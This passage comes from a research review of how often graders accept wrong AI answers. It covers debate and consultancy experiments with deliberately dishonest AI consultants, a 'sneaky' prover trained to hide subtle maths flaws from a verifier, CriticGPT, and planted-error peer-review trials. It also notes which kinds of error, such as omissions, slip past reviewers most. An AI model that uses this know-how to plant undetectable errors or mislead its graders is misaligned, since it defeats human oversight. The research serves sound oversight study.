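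An f of 33% to 38% is close to the 40% that Khan and colleagues measured when people saw the two answers and no argument. The comparison is rough because the questions were different, but it suggests that the dishonest GPT-4-Turbo consultants mostly kept graders from learning anything, and didn't push them far towards the wrong answer. The honest consultants raised the share of correct answers accepted from 60% to about 90%. Someone relying on the verdicts would still accept roughly one wrong answer in three.

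### What happens as the experts become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues varied how persuasive the experts were by changing how many drafts the selecting model had to choose from. That model couldn't see the story, so it chose the draft that would sound most convincing to a grader who couldn't see it either. They mostly replaced the human graders with language models, which these papers call judges, so that they could run enough comparisons.

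In consultancy, selecting the expert model's argument from more drafts made the model judges less accurate. This is probably because selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for correct ones, which the expert model's training had already made it good at. Most first drafts for a wrong answer were weak, and selection could find the rare one with a misleading but plausible reading of the story.

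In debate, selection made the same judges more accurate because both sides improved, but the side with the right answer improved more. That side had better material to choose from, and the other side couldn't hide the passages that hurt its case. In a smaller test, human graders were similarly more accurate when the debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo than when they were copies of either of two weaker models.

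In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to persuade a judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Consultancy training made the consultants more persuasive but did not clearly raise or lower the judge's accuracy.

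However, a flat accuracy can hide a rising f. When half of the answers are wrong, the share of answers that a judge accepts is (h + f)/2, and the share of verdicts that are right is (h + 1 − f)/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives

f = share accepted − accuracy + ½

The judge accepted 36% of consultants' answers before the persuasion training and about 50% after it. Accuracy averaged 68% across the stages of training. If it was 68% both before and after, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 18% to 32% for wrong answers and from 54% to 68% for correct ones. The training made the judge more willing to believe both honest and dishonest consultants, and the two changes cancelled out, so accuracy did not reflect the increase in accepted wrong answers.

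The consultants' behaviour fits that reading. By the end of training, they used 70% fewer quotations than at the start, although the size of the drop varied a lot. In their second speech, 98% of the quoted material was repeated from the first. Repetition works equally well for true and false answers, so it raises h and f together. Arnesen and colleagues found that these habits persuaded a different model, GPT-4o, less reliably, whereas the debaters' skills carried over well.

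Arnesen and colleagues also criticise the model judge in the earlier experiment for being too agreeable, because it sided with the most persuasive consultants over 90% of the time. That rate and the 54% accuracy that Khan and colleagues report for model judges in consultancy together imply an f of at least 86%. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* reran Khan and colleagues' code with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and no selection among drafts. It found that the judge was less accurate when a consultant defended the wrong answer than when it had no help. The rerun used only 40 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of up to 8 points. People were much harder to fool than these model judges, so the judges are a poor guide to f for a human grader.

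The judges' different starting points help explain why the two consultancy results differ. When a judge already accepts nearly every correct answer, h can barely rise, so greater persuasiveness mainly gets more wrong answers accepted, and accuracy falls. The more sceptical judge that Arnesen and colleagues trained initially rejected almost half of the correct answers, so both h and f could rise. Human graders in consultancy accepted about 90% of correct answers in both human experiments. By the same reasoning, a more persuasive consultant would mostly raise f, the rate at which they accept wrong answers.

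### Why debate failed to help in earlier experiments

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues reported their negative results in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* and a two-turn follow-up. A year later, Michael and colleagues used the same set of questions but did not let graders see the text, which the earlier graders could read for 90 seconds. They also let graders ask questions and made debaters keep defending their claims for as long as the grader wanted.

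The later results suggest that hiding the source text from graders mattered most. Khan and colleagues found that graders who could question the debaters were no more accurate than graders who read a fixed transcript, so interaction probably wasn't the deciding factor. Arnesen and colleagues found that one-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttal, helped their judge as much as two-turn debates. Their judge was a model, so this is weaker evidence about people.

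To test how much the rebuttals mattered, Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants' arguments side by side, one for each answer, written independently. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in debate and 68% with a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from seeing the best case for each answer. This is useful for designing grading procedures, because two independent arguments are easier to arrange than a live debate. Stronger debaters might still benefit more from rebuttal than the 8-billion-parameter model tested here.

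### Letting graders abstain

Graders are unsure about some of the verdicts they get wrong, so an organiser can improve accuracy by setting aside verdicts with low stated confidence. Khan and colleagues tried this on the debates that graders read as finished transcripts. Dropping every verdict below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and graders were 94% accurate on those.

Since accuracy over all the debates was 88%, the discarded verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time. Out of 100 questions, the rule removed about eight of the twelve wrong verdicts, along with 27 correct ones. This is worthwhile if someone can settle those 35 questions by a slower method. If the organiser leaves them out, the score covers an easier set of questions than the benchmark is supposed to cover.

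Abstention depends on graders knowing when they might be wrong. Khan and colleagues' graders tended to be underconfident in debates, so their high-confidence verdicts were reliable. Michael and colleagues' graders were overconfident when they were most sure. In human debates, they were right 88% of the time when at least 95% confident, compared with 84% overall. Khan and colleagues found that graders were less accurate in consultancy than in debate at every confidence threshold. A consultant who hides the decisive passage also removes the grader's best reason to feel unsure, so abstention is likely to help least against a consultant who lies well.

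### How far the results carry over

In both human experiments, the grader could trust every highlighted quotation. Of the sixteen graders who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. Model judges became less accurate when the experts could argue but not quote, and more accurate when the experts could only quote. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest expert could make up an entire alternative story. In a physics answer, the equivalent of an unverified quotation would be a reference or a measurement that the grader can't check. An f measured with verified evidence is probably too low for such answers.

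Having two answers to choose between also helps the grader. A grader who exposes a lie about one answer knows the other is correct, and can use the rival answer to decide what to ask about. A benchmark grader usually sees only one answer. Graders also stay suspicious because half the experts are dishonest, which lowers f.

The stories were fiction, so graders had no opinions to defend. Debate has also beaten consultancy, by 4 to 10 percentage points, when people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change on which they already held views. Other results are mixed. Arnesen and colleagues note that another group, using model judges, found an advantage for debate on reading comprehension but couldn't reproduce it on other kinds of task.

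*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) raises a different objection, which is that these experiments treat lying as defending an incorrect answer, whereas a liar must also believe the answer is false. In its own experiments, which used subjective questions, models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. If the same is true of factual questions, a model that sincerely believes a wrong answer could convince more graders than one that defends it only because it was told to. The short-story experiments didn't test this, because every expert who argued for a wrong answer had been told to do so.

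## Results when non-experts can read the whole argument

A dishonest expert in the short-story experiments could win by leaving out a passage the grader had never seen. That tactic doesn't work on a grader who has the whole question and solution, because the mistake is in the text they can read. Graders can still miss it if they lack the time to find it or the knowledge to recognise it.

People in the experiments below often accepted a model's ordinary mistakes. In the experiment with the clearest figures, they did so more than 60% of the time. None of the experiments gives an adversarial gap, because none reports how often the same graders accepted ordinary and deliberate errors under the same conditions.

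### Training a model to explain and to mislead

Kirchner and colleagues wanted a model whose solutions to grade-school maths problems people could check, and they trained a skilled adversary along the way. They used two language models from the GPT-4 family. The prover writes solutions. The verifier, a model built with about a thousandth of the computing power, scores how likely each solution is to be right. A program compares the final answers with the known ones, so the ground truth doesn't depend on either model. Training goes in rounds:

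1. The prover writes many solutions to each problem. The researchers take equal numbers of correct and wrong ones and train the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains. For each problem, the prompt gives the prover one of two roles at random. The helpful role asks for a detailed explanation. The sneaky role also asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and tells the prover not to point it out.
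3. In the helpful role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
4. The researchers add the new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training data and start the next round. Both models restart from their original state, so only the verifier's training data changes between rounds.

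The reward formula favours persuasion. The researchers compare several solutions to the same problem, all written in the same role, by subtracting the group's average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average gets −1. A solution 0.8 above the average gets 0.8 if its answer suits the role and −0.8 if it doesn't. A sneaky solution is therefore penalised if it is convincing but accidentally right.

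Another version of the reward gave priority to the assigned role, helpful or sneaky, and worked less well. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly settled into different styles, which the verifier could learn to recognise without checking any mathematics. Even with the better reward, a very small model could tell the two apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than guessing in the last. An experiment that used sneaky solutions from the first round would partly test whether graders can recognise a style.

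The errors also became harder to find. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes two sneaky solutions to a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In the first round, the prover correctly calculated that Shawna is 9, then wrote that five times 9 is 36. In the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in the third-round solution is right, so a grader who checks only the arithmetic will accept it.

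### What the contractors' verdicts show

In the main experiment with people, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. They saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions, never learned which of their verdicts were right, and worked for at most four hours. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 verdicts and left out four contractors who did no better than chance.

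As training went on, the contractors became faster and more accurate at grading the helpful prover's solutions. By the last round, they were as accurate as they had been on the untrained model's solutions, although the prover now solved far more problems. Training the model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to grade. They grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became unintelligible. According to OpenAI, time-limited graders made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised solutions. The graders' accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

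Some of those extra errors may come from how the experiment defined a right verdict. Contractors had instructions to judge the whole solution, but the answer key depended only on the final answer. A contractor who rejected garbled working that ended in the right number was following the instructions, but this counted as a mistake. The correctness-only model produced many such solutions, so the drop in accuracy may partly reflect a lower h rather than a higher f.

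This experiment belongs to the typical condition because nobody had asked for a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues' training made people worse at grading, probably because it rewarded wrong solutions that looked right. Kirchner and colleagues knew the correct answer to every problem, so they could take reward away from the helpful prover when it was convincing but wrong. When they rewarded a prover only for being convincing, contractors' accuracy did not change significantly over the rounds.

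That last result, like all the results on sneaky solutions, comes from a small pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. They labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly at first, and a smaller share in each later round. If nearly all of those solutions were wrong, as the training intended, then f rose. But because the contractors saw the rounds in order, they may have become less accurate because they grew tired or bored. Practice can't explain the fall, since it would have made them more accurate.

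We can't subtract one experiment's error rate from the other's because the graders and time limits differed. Kirchner and colleagues also plot a single accuracy figure for each round, which combines h and f. But their models are well suited to measuring the gap, because the same prover makes both honest and deliberate mistakes depending on its role, often on the same problems. By the last round, the two kinds of mistake are hard to tell apart by style.

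### Separating the solution from its explanation

Training a prover to write solutions that are easy to check made it less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover was 60% accurate on the maths problems, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness. They propose using two models instead. The first, a solver, is trained only for correct answers and then frozen. The second, a translator, rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer.

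In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the translated solutions got 56.9%. Their own version of the original method got 22.3%. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would perform, but they show that a translator can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

Kim and Lee ran no experiments with people. Their translator rewrites the solver's solutions but keeps the answers, even in the 43% that are wrong. Their results don't show whether the tidier versions make those mistakes easier for a person to find or easier to believe.

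Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it can avoid that answer without having to solve the problem. An adversary that isn't told the correct answer will sometimes argue for it by accident.

### Equal trust in correct and wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 adults 40 multiple-choice questions each, on subjects from medicine to law, with an AI system's answer and explanation. A Llama model explained the correct answer to 10 of the questions and wrote deliberately misleading explanations for wrong answers to the other 30. The researchers checked the explanations and removed the ones that seemed least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

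People gave the explanation as their reason for about 65% of their ratings, for both correct and wrong answers. In those cases, mean trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones. The p-value of 0.25 implies a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −0.04 to 0.16, so any real difference is small. The interval should probably be a little wider, because the analysis treats one person's ratings as independent. When people relied on what they already knew, mean trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

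Participants chose their reason after reading the answer. Those who recognised a mistake would probably say they had relied on their own knowledge rather than the explanation. The people who cited the explanation are therefore mostly those who couldn't tell whether the answer was right, so we should expect them to trust correct and wrong answers about equally, even if explanations don't make people worse at telling the two apart.

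People trusted wrong answers about one point less on easy questions than on hard ones, so knowledge seems to protect them. But people who said they relied on their own knowledge still rated wrong answers above the middle of the scale.

Fan and colleagues call the difference in trust between misleading and correct explanations the "trust miscalibration gap". The experiment included no ordinary mistakes to compare with the deliberately wrong answers, so this is not an adversarial gap.

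We also can't convert the trust scores into acceptance rates. Suppose a rating of 5 or more counts as acceptance. An average of 4.5 could mean an acceptance rate of 88%, if seven people in eight rate an answer 5 and the other rates it 1, or 17%, if five people in six rate it 4 and the other rates it 7. Repeating the experiment with a final accept-or-reject question and some of the model's honest mistakes added would measure the gap directly.

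### Graders who defer to the model

Some experiments on ordinary mistakes recorded people's answers as well as their trust. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could chat with a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model alone, and suggested that careful questioning had helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and suggest that a simpler strategy contributed, in which people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. In the longer preprint, *Confirmation bias* (2025), they report that participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly.

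That strategy can raise accuracy while leaving f very high. Suppose a model gets 75 of 100 two-option questions right. A grader knows 40 of the answers, including 10 that the model gets wrong, and accepts the model's answer to every other question. Alone, the grader would average 70 by guessing on the other 60. With the model, the grader scores 85, which is higher than either scores alone. But the grader has accepted 15 of the model's 25 mistakes, so f is 60%. If a better model no longer makes the 10 mistakes the grader could spot, it scores 85 alone. The grader still scores 85 with its help but now accepts all 15 of its mistakes, so f is 100%.

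Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments in which they told participants that a model was usually but not always correct. In the first, 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions each, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They answered, chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers had recorded the model's own answers beforehand and chose the questions so that exactly three of the four were right.

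Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. In the 192 cases where the model was wrong, they ended up with the right answer 72 times. Counting anyone who stayed exactly undecided as having accepted, they accepted 62.5% of the wrong answers (f), with a margin of error of about 7 points. The overall accuracy implies that they accepted about 82% of the model's correct answers.

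Even this f may be too low. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model switched to arguing for the right answer during the chat. Leaving those conversations out raises f to about 70%. In another 40, participants noticed contradictions in the model's answers, combined its answers to different questions, or did both. A competent adversary would keep its answers consistent. If it had prevented all 60 of these successes, f would have been 94%, though some participants would surely have found another way to the right answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives well.

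Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong, although this comparison wasn't planned in advance. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, which wasn't a clear improvement and was still below 75%. Their higher accuracy when the model was wrong agrees with Arnesen and colleagues' finding that two independent arguments help a judge, and here the judges were people.

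### More time and a search engine

The second experiment gave graders far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers were right on 74% without the list and 73% with it.

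Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened in a group who could earn $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who confirms a few of the many true statements in a long explanation may come to trust its conclusion too.

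Three-quarters of GPT-4's answers were correct. If graders who were 74% accurate accepted 85% of the correct answers, they must have accepted 59% of the wrong ones. If they accepted 95% of the correct answers, they must have accepted 89% of the wrong ones.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two of them scored about 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%. We would expect this if seeing the answer pulled most people's scores towards GPT-4's own, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, but it is worth testing, and an organiser could do so easily by asking some graders to work out their own answer before they see the model's.

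### Students grading circuit solutions

Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction*, asked 24 undergraduates who had taken or were taking a digital logic course to compare AI solutions to ten circuit problems. For each problem, a student picked two of three models (from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic), knowing which was which, and said whether the first, the second, both or neither had answered correctly.

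All three models got the first seven problems wrong. One problem was to find the order in which a circuit with unusual wiring steps through its states. The correct order begins 0, 6, 2, 5, but the models treated the circuit as a textbook counter and began 0, 1, 2, 3. Checking such an answer requires tracing signals through the diagram one clock tick at a time. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report in *Plausibility as Failure* that people evaluating AI answers relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and people grading the circuit problems could easily do the same.

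Across those seven problems, 68% of the students' judgments called at least one wrong answer correct. Each judgment covered two wrong answers, so the false acceptance rate f is between 34%, if every mistaken judgment accepted only one of them, and 68%, if every mistaken judgment accepted both. The question also asked which model was correct, which hints that at least one of them was.

The answer key is also open to doubt. Thota and colleagues had another AI system compare the models' answers with the official solutions, with no partial credit. On two of the seven problems, the models designed circuits that did the required job but broke a rule about how to connect the parts. A student who approved one of those designs had missed a condition in the question, which is a smaller mistake than believing a circuit that doesn't work. The paper also gives the OpenAI model's name as GPT-5.2 Pro in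 one place and GPT-4 in another, so it is unclear how recent the model was.

The experiment had only seven problems and 24 students, and it didn't reward careful grading, so it can't give a precise estimate of f. But it shows that people with some training in a subject can still accept many wrong answers when checking takes a lot of work.

### What each experiment measured

The percentages below are calculated from the published totals.

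| Study | Grader | Adversary | Correct answers accepted (h) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues, main experiment | 75 contractors, 45 seconds per solution | None | Combined with f in one accuracy figure | Combined with h | Deliberate errors |
| Kirchner and colleagues, pilot | 10 contractors, 1 minute per solution | Model trained to fool a small verifier | Not reported | Probably rose over the rounds | Comparable ordinary mistakes |
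| Fan and colleagues | 205 adults | Model told to argue for a wrong answer | Trust ratings only | Trust ratings only | Verdicts and ordinary mistakes |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 192 people who could question the model | None | About 82% | 62.5% | Deliberate errors |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | 106 freelancers, about 20 minutes of research per question | None | 85% to 95% (assumed) | 59% to 89% on that assumption | Deliberate errors |
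| Thota and colleagues | 24 students with some training | None | Not reported | Between 34% and 68% | Deliberate errors |

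## How often expert reviewers catch deliberately planted errors

Few of the graders in those experiments were experts, and experts might do much better. In the 1990s, medical journals tested their reviewers by sending them manuscripts with planted errors, and software researchers have since done the same with bugs. Most of these tests measure how often experts miss an error when nobody is arguing that it is correct.

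### Manuscripts with planted errors

Godlee and two colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers from the journal's database. The 221 who replied commented on about two weaknesses each on average, a quarter of the total. Smith (1997) reports in *Peer review* that nobody found more than five and 16% found none. If every reviewer had the same one-in-four chance of finding each weakness, about 10% would have found none, so a careless minority can't account for most of the misses.

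Some reviewers in this trial did not see the authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. Neither change affected how many weaknesses they found. One group received the paper as an ordinary review request and didn't know it was a test. Its results didn't differ significantly from the others'.

Also in 1998, Baxt and colleagues gave reviewers a fictitious manuscript containing deliberate errors. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of the reviewers did not realise that the manuscript's results failed to support its conclusions. Of these trials, this one comes closest to showing whether experts believe a wrong conclusion. The 68% figure is still not a false acceptance rate, because some of those reviewers may have rejected the manuscript for another reason.

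The largest trial involved about 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Schroter, Black and colleagues inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials (*Effects of training on quality of peer review*, 2004). Reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33% (Schroter, Black and colleagues, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008).

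After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, a second received a self-taught course, and a third had no training. On the second paper, the trained groups found about three major errors and the untrained group found 2.1. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for earlier performance. A Cochrane review of ten studies concludes that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

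### Why the verdicts look better than the error counts

Reviewers recommended rejection far more often than one would expect from the number of errors they caught. For the second paper, 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 84% of the workshop group and 92% of the self-taught group. Since reviewers could also ask for revisions, at most 24% of the untrained group would have accepted the paper unchanged.

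One reason is that the paper had so many errors. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of finding each major error, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one of nine major errors is then 96%. A wrong AI answer may contain a single decisive mistake, as the heat-flow proof did, and a grader with the same 30% chance of finding it would accept the answer 70% of the time. These figures are rough because some errors are much easier to find than others.

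These trials also can't give a hit rate (h), because every manuscript was faulty and a reviewer who rejected everything would have had a perfect record. It is therefore unclear whether training made reviewers better judges or just stricter. On the third paper, the self-taught group no longer found significantly more errors than the untrained group but still recommended rejection more often (91% against 74%), which suggests that training made them stricter.

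In Godlee's trial, reviewers who did not know who had written the paper found about as many weaknesses as those who did know, but their odds of recommending rejection were half as high (95% interval 0.3 to 1.0). An experimenter who wants to know why graders accept wrong answers should therefore record both their verdicts and the errors they find.

### Did the reviewers simply stop looking?

Reviewers may notice more errors than they write down. Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who reviewed the paper with eight errors, later explained that she had told the journal the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted more. They never asked. Her score on a count of errors is three out of eight, even though she had done a reviewer's job.

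Schroter and colleagues accept that some of their reviewers may also have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. But stopping early should mainly lower the counts of reviewers who rejected the paper, and the reviewers who didn't reject it found fewer errors. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper identified this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not. Reviewers who don't reject a paper have little reason to leave such a serious flaw unmentioned, so most of them had probably missed it.

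The trials may also understate expert ability because the BMJ reviewers worked unpaid and the papers could fall outside their specialty. Callaham found that reviewers whom editors rated highly reported twice as many flaws as those rated poorly. But how often a reviewer recommended acceptance was a poor guide to how well they detected flaws in a fictitious manuscript, so an organiser who picks strict graders won't necessarily get accurate ones.

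### Planted bugs and AI critics

Code review resembles grading more closely, because the reviewer is often checking something a model wrote. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested reviewers with and without help from an AI critic, a model that reads a question and an answer and comments on the answer's faults.

Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in review. They were told to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs noticeably harder to find. Other contractors from the same pool then reviewed the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took about fifty minutes per example and could run the code.

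CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained for this task, and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a particular software library. They add that some people could surely outperform the models, but that these were the experienced contractors OpenAI used to train ChatGPT.

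The researchers measured how help from CriticGPT affected reviews of a second set of bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had already noticed. Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Their reviews were substantially more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and raters preferred them 60% of the time. CriticGPT invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people working alone did, and contractors who started from its comments did so at a rate in between.

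A real bug that the critic points out lowers a grader's false acceptance rate (f), but an invented one can lead the grader to reject a correct answer, which lowers h. The reviews alone don't show which effect is larger. McAleese and colleagues also had contractors give verdicts. Each contractor had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, without running any code. Critics did not help significantly. The researchers had sampled from the model many times to find solutions that people struggled to tell apart, and the critics couldn't spot the bugs in the wrong ones either.

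This study also comes close to measuring an adversarial gap. Contractors found the inserted bugs harder to catch than the ones ChatGPT had made by accident. But a person had already caught every accidental bug in the set, so the set left out the mistakes that people miss, and a gap calculated from it would be too large.

The contractors did miss such mistakes in practice. CriticGPT reviewed many answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly. The two sets of answers were not the same. Nobody established which answers really had faults, so some of the 24% may be cases where people believed in a fault that CriticGPT had invented.

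### Later work on AI reviewers

A critic can also narrow a reviewer's attention. In a controlled experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gave some developers an automated review to start from. These developers found no more of the injected bugs than those who worked entirely by hand, and they found hardly any that the automated review had not listed. When the starting review listed every injected bug, developers usually kept them all. Their results depended heavily on the starting review, which suggests that a person is likely to miss a wrong answer if the critic has missed it.

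Whether a reviewer finds a bug depends on what the reviewer must know to recognize it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested only AI reviewers, on bugs that break an unstated convention of some field. One program calculated a tax at a flat rate instead of using brackets, and another divided insurance premiums by a fixed 365 days. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how obscure the convention was. A specialist who knows the convention could catch a bug that can't be detected from the code's logic alone.

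In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) gave AI systems the same task the BMJ gave its reviewers, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Dishonest consultants in the short-story experiments also won mostly by leaving things out.

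Litvak did not measure false positives, so a tool could have done well by objecting to almost everything. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both detection and false positives. Its AI checker found 60% of 90 injected mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263 (83%) of the 316 mistakes it reported in a separate set of papers. The AI tools' detection rates are mostly higher than the BMJ reviewers' 29% to 33%, but the papers and errors differed too much to show that AI tools are better than people at finding errors.

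False alarms also take up reviewers' time. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 53% of developers complained that AI comments were too long or complex, and 39% that there were too many. Reviewers who get used to skimming a critic's comments may miss an important one.

### Experts judging AI output in their own field

The clearest figures on experts who receive wrong advice come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. With each image they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. They deliberately made twelve of the other forty wrong.

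| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested rating was wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many images correctly as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half wrong. They had the image in front of them, and the suggestion was a number with no supporting argument, from a source that had been reliable so far.

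Part of the drop may be because correct suggestions raised accuracy in the middle column. But wrong advice can also make people less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below its starting level. The paper adds that AI explanations do not reliably prevent this, and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

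*EduPanel* (2026) gives approximate values for both h and f. Education experts said how much they agreed with an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. Counting the rest as accepted gives an h of 90% and an f of 56%. The true f is probably somewhat lower, since some experts who didn't clearly disagree may have been undecided.

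The same experts rarely changed their own ratings of the videos after seeing the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings when the AI's assessment was wrong and 17% when it was right. People who form a view before they see the AI's answer may be harder to sway than the radiologists were, but the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

Other studies looked at mistakes a model made while attempting correct answers. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reproduces results from a large collection of AI-written proofs, in which human graders were 90.4% accurate. They did far better than the peer reviewers, but if half of the proofs were correct and the graders accepted 95% of those, they still accepted about 14% of the wrong ones.

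Experts can also correct an AI system grading other AI systems. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge reported 29 errors in AI-written proofs, but mathematicians found that three of the proofs were correct. The judge had compared those three with a longer published proof that covered both squares and cubes, and it treated the lack of a cubes case as a mistake, although the statement to be proved concerned only squares. The experts read the judge's analysis before deciding, so we don't know how many of the other 26 errors they would have found by themselves.

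*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists evaluate reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. In 13 cases, an AI system accepted a criticism that both experts had rejected. Ten of these criticisms were AI-written and shared a precise-sounding technical style, which seems to have led the AI system, but not the experts, to accept them. This is some evidence that expertise protects people from being persuaded by a confident tone. But both experts rejected every criticism in these 13 cases, so they can't include any criticism that fooled the experts too.

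Experts can sometimes rely on more than their own reading, though few graders have that kind of support. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found no surviving confirmed substantive error in the main results it examined. This finding rests partly on computer-checkable formal proofs and other mathematicians' independent follow-up work, and the paper does not claim that human reviewers have reconstructed every proof.

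### From undefended errors to defended ones

An adversary that only plants errors is the weakest of those ranked earlier. Any stronger adversary that can't think of a convincing defence can still insert the same error and leave the rest of the answer alone. The planted rate (the share of answers with a planted error that experts accept) is therefore a lower limit on the worst-case f under the same protocol.

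A particular adversary may still get fewer errors past experts than the rate for planted errors suggests, because a bad argument can give an error away, as GPT-4's clumsy lies did in the short-story experiments. A skilled adversary can get more past them, even without rhetoric, by choosing the kind of error that experts find least often. Schroter and colleagues single out errors about a study's context as ones that reviewers tend to miss, so an adversary would have no reason to use biased randomisation instead.

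The lower limit applies only to work like journal review. A journal reviewer reads a whole manuscript and offers general advice, whereas a grader may be paid for a day to check one proof. Experts who know that their only task is to find a fatal error should find more of them, in which case the 30% detection rate from the BMJ trial would underestimate how many they catch.

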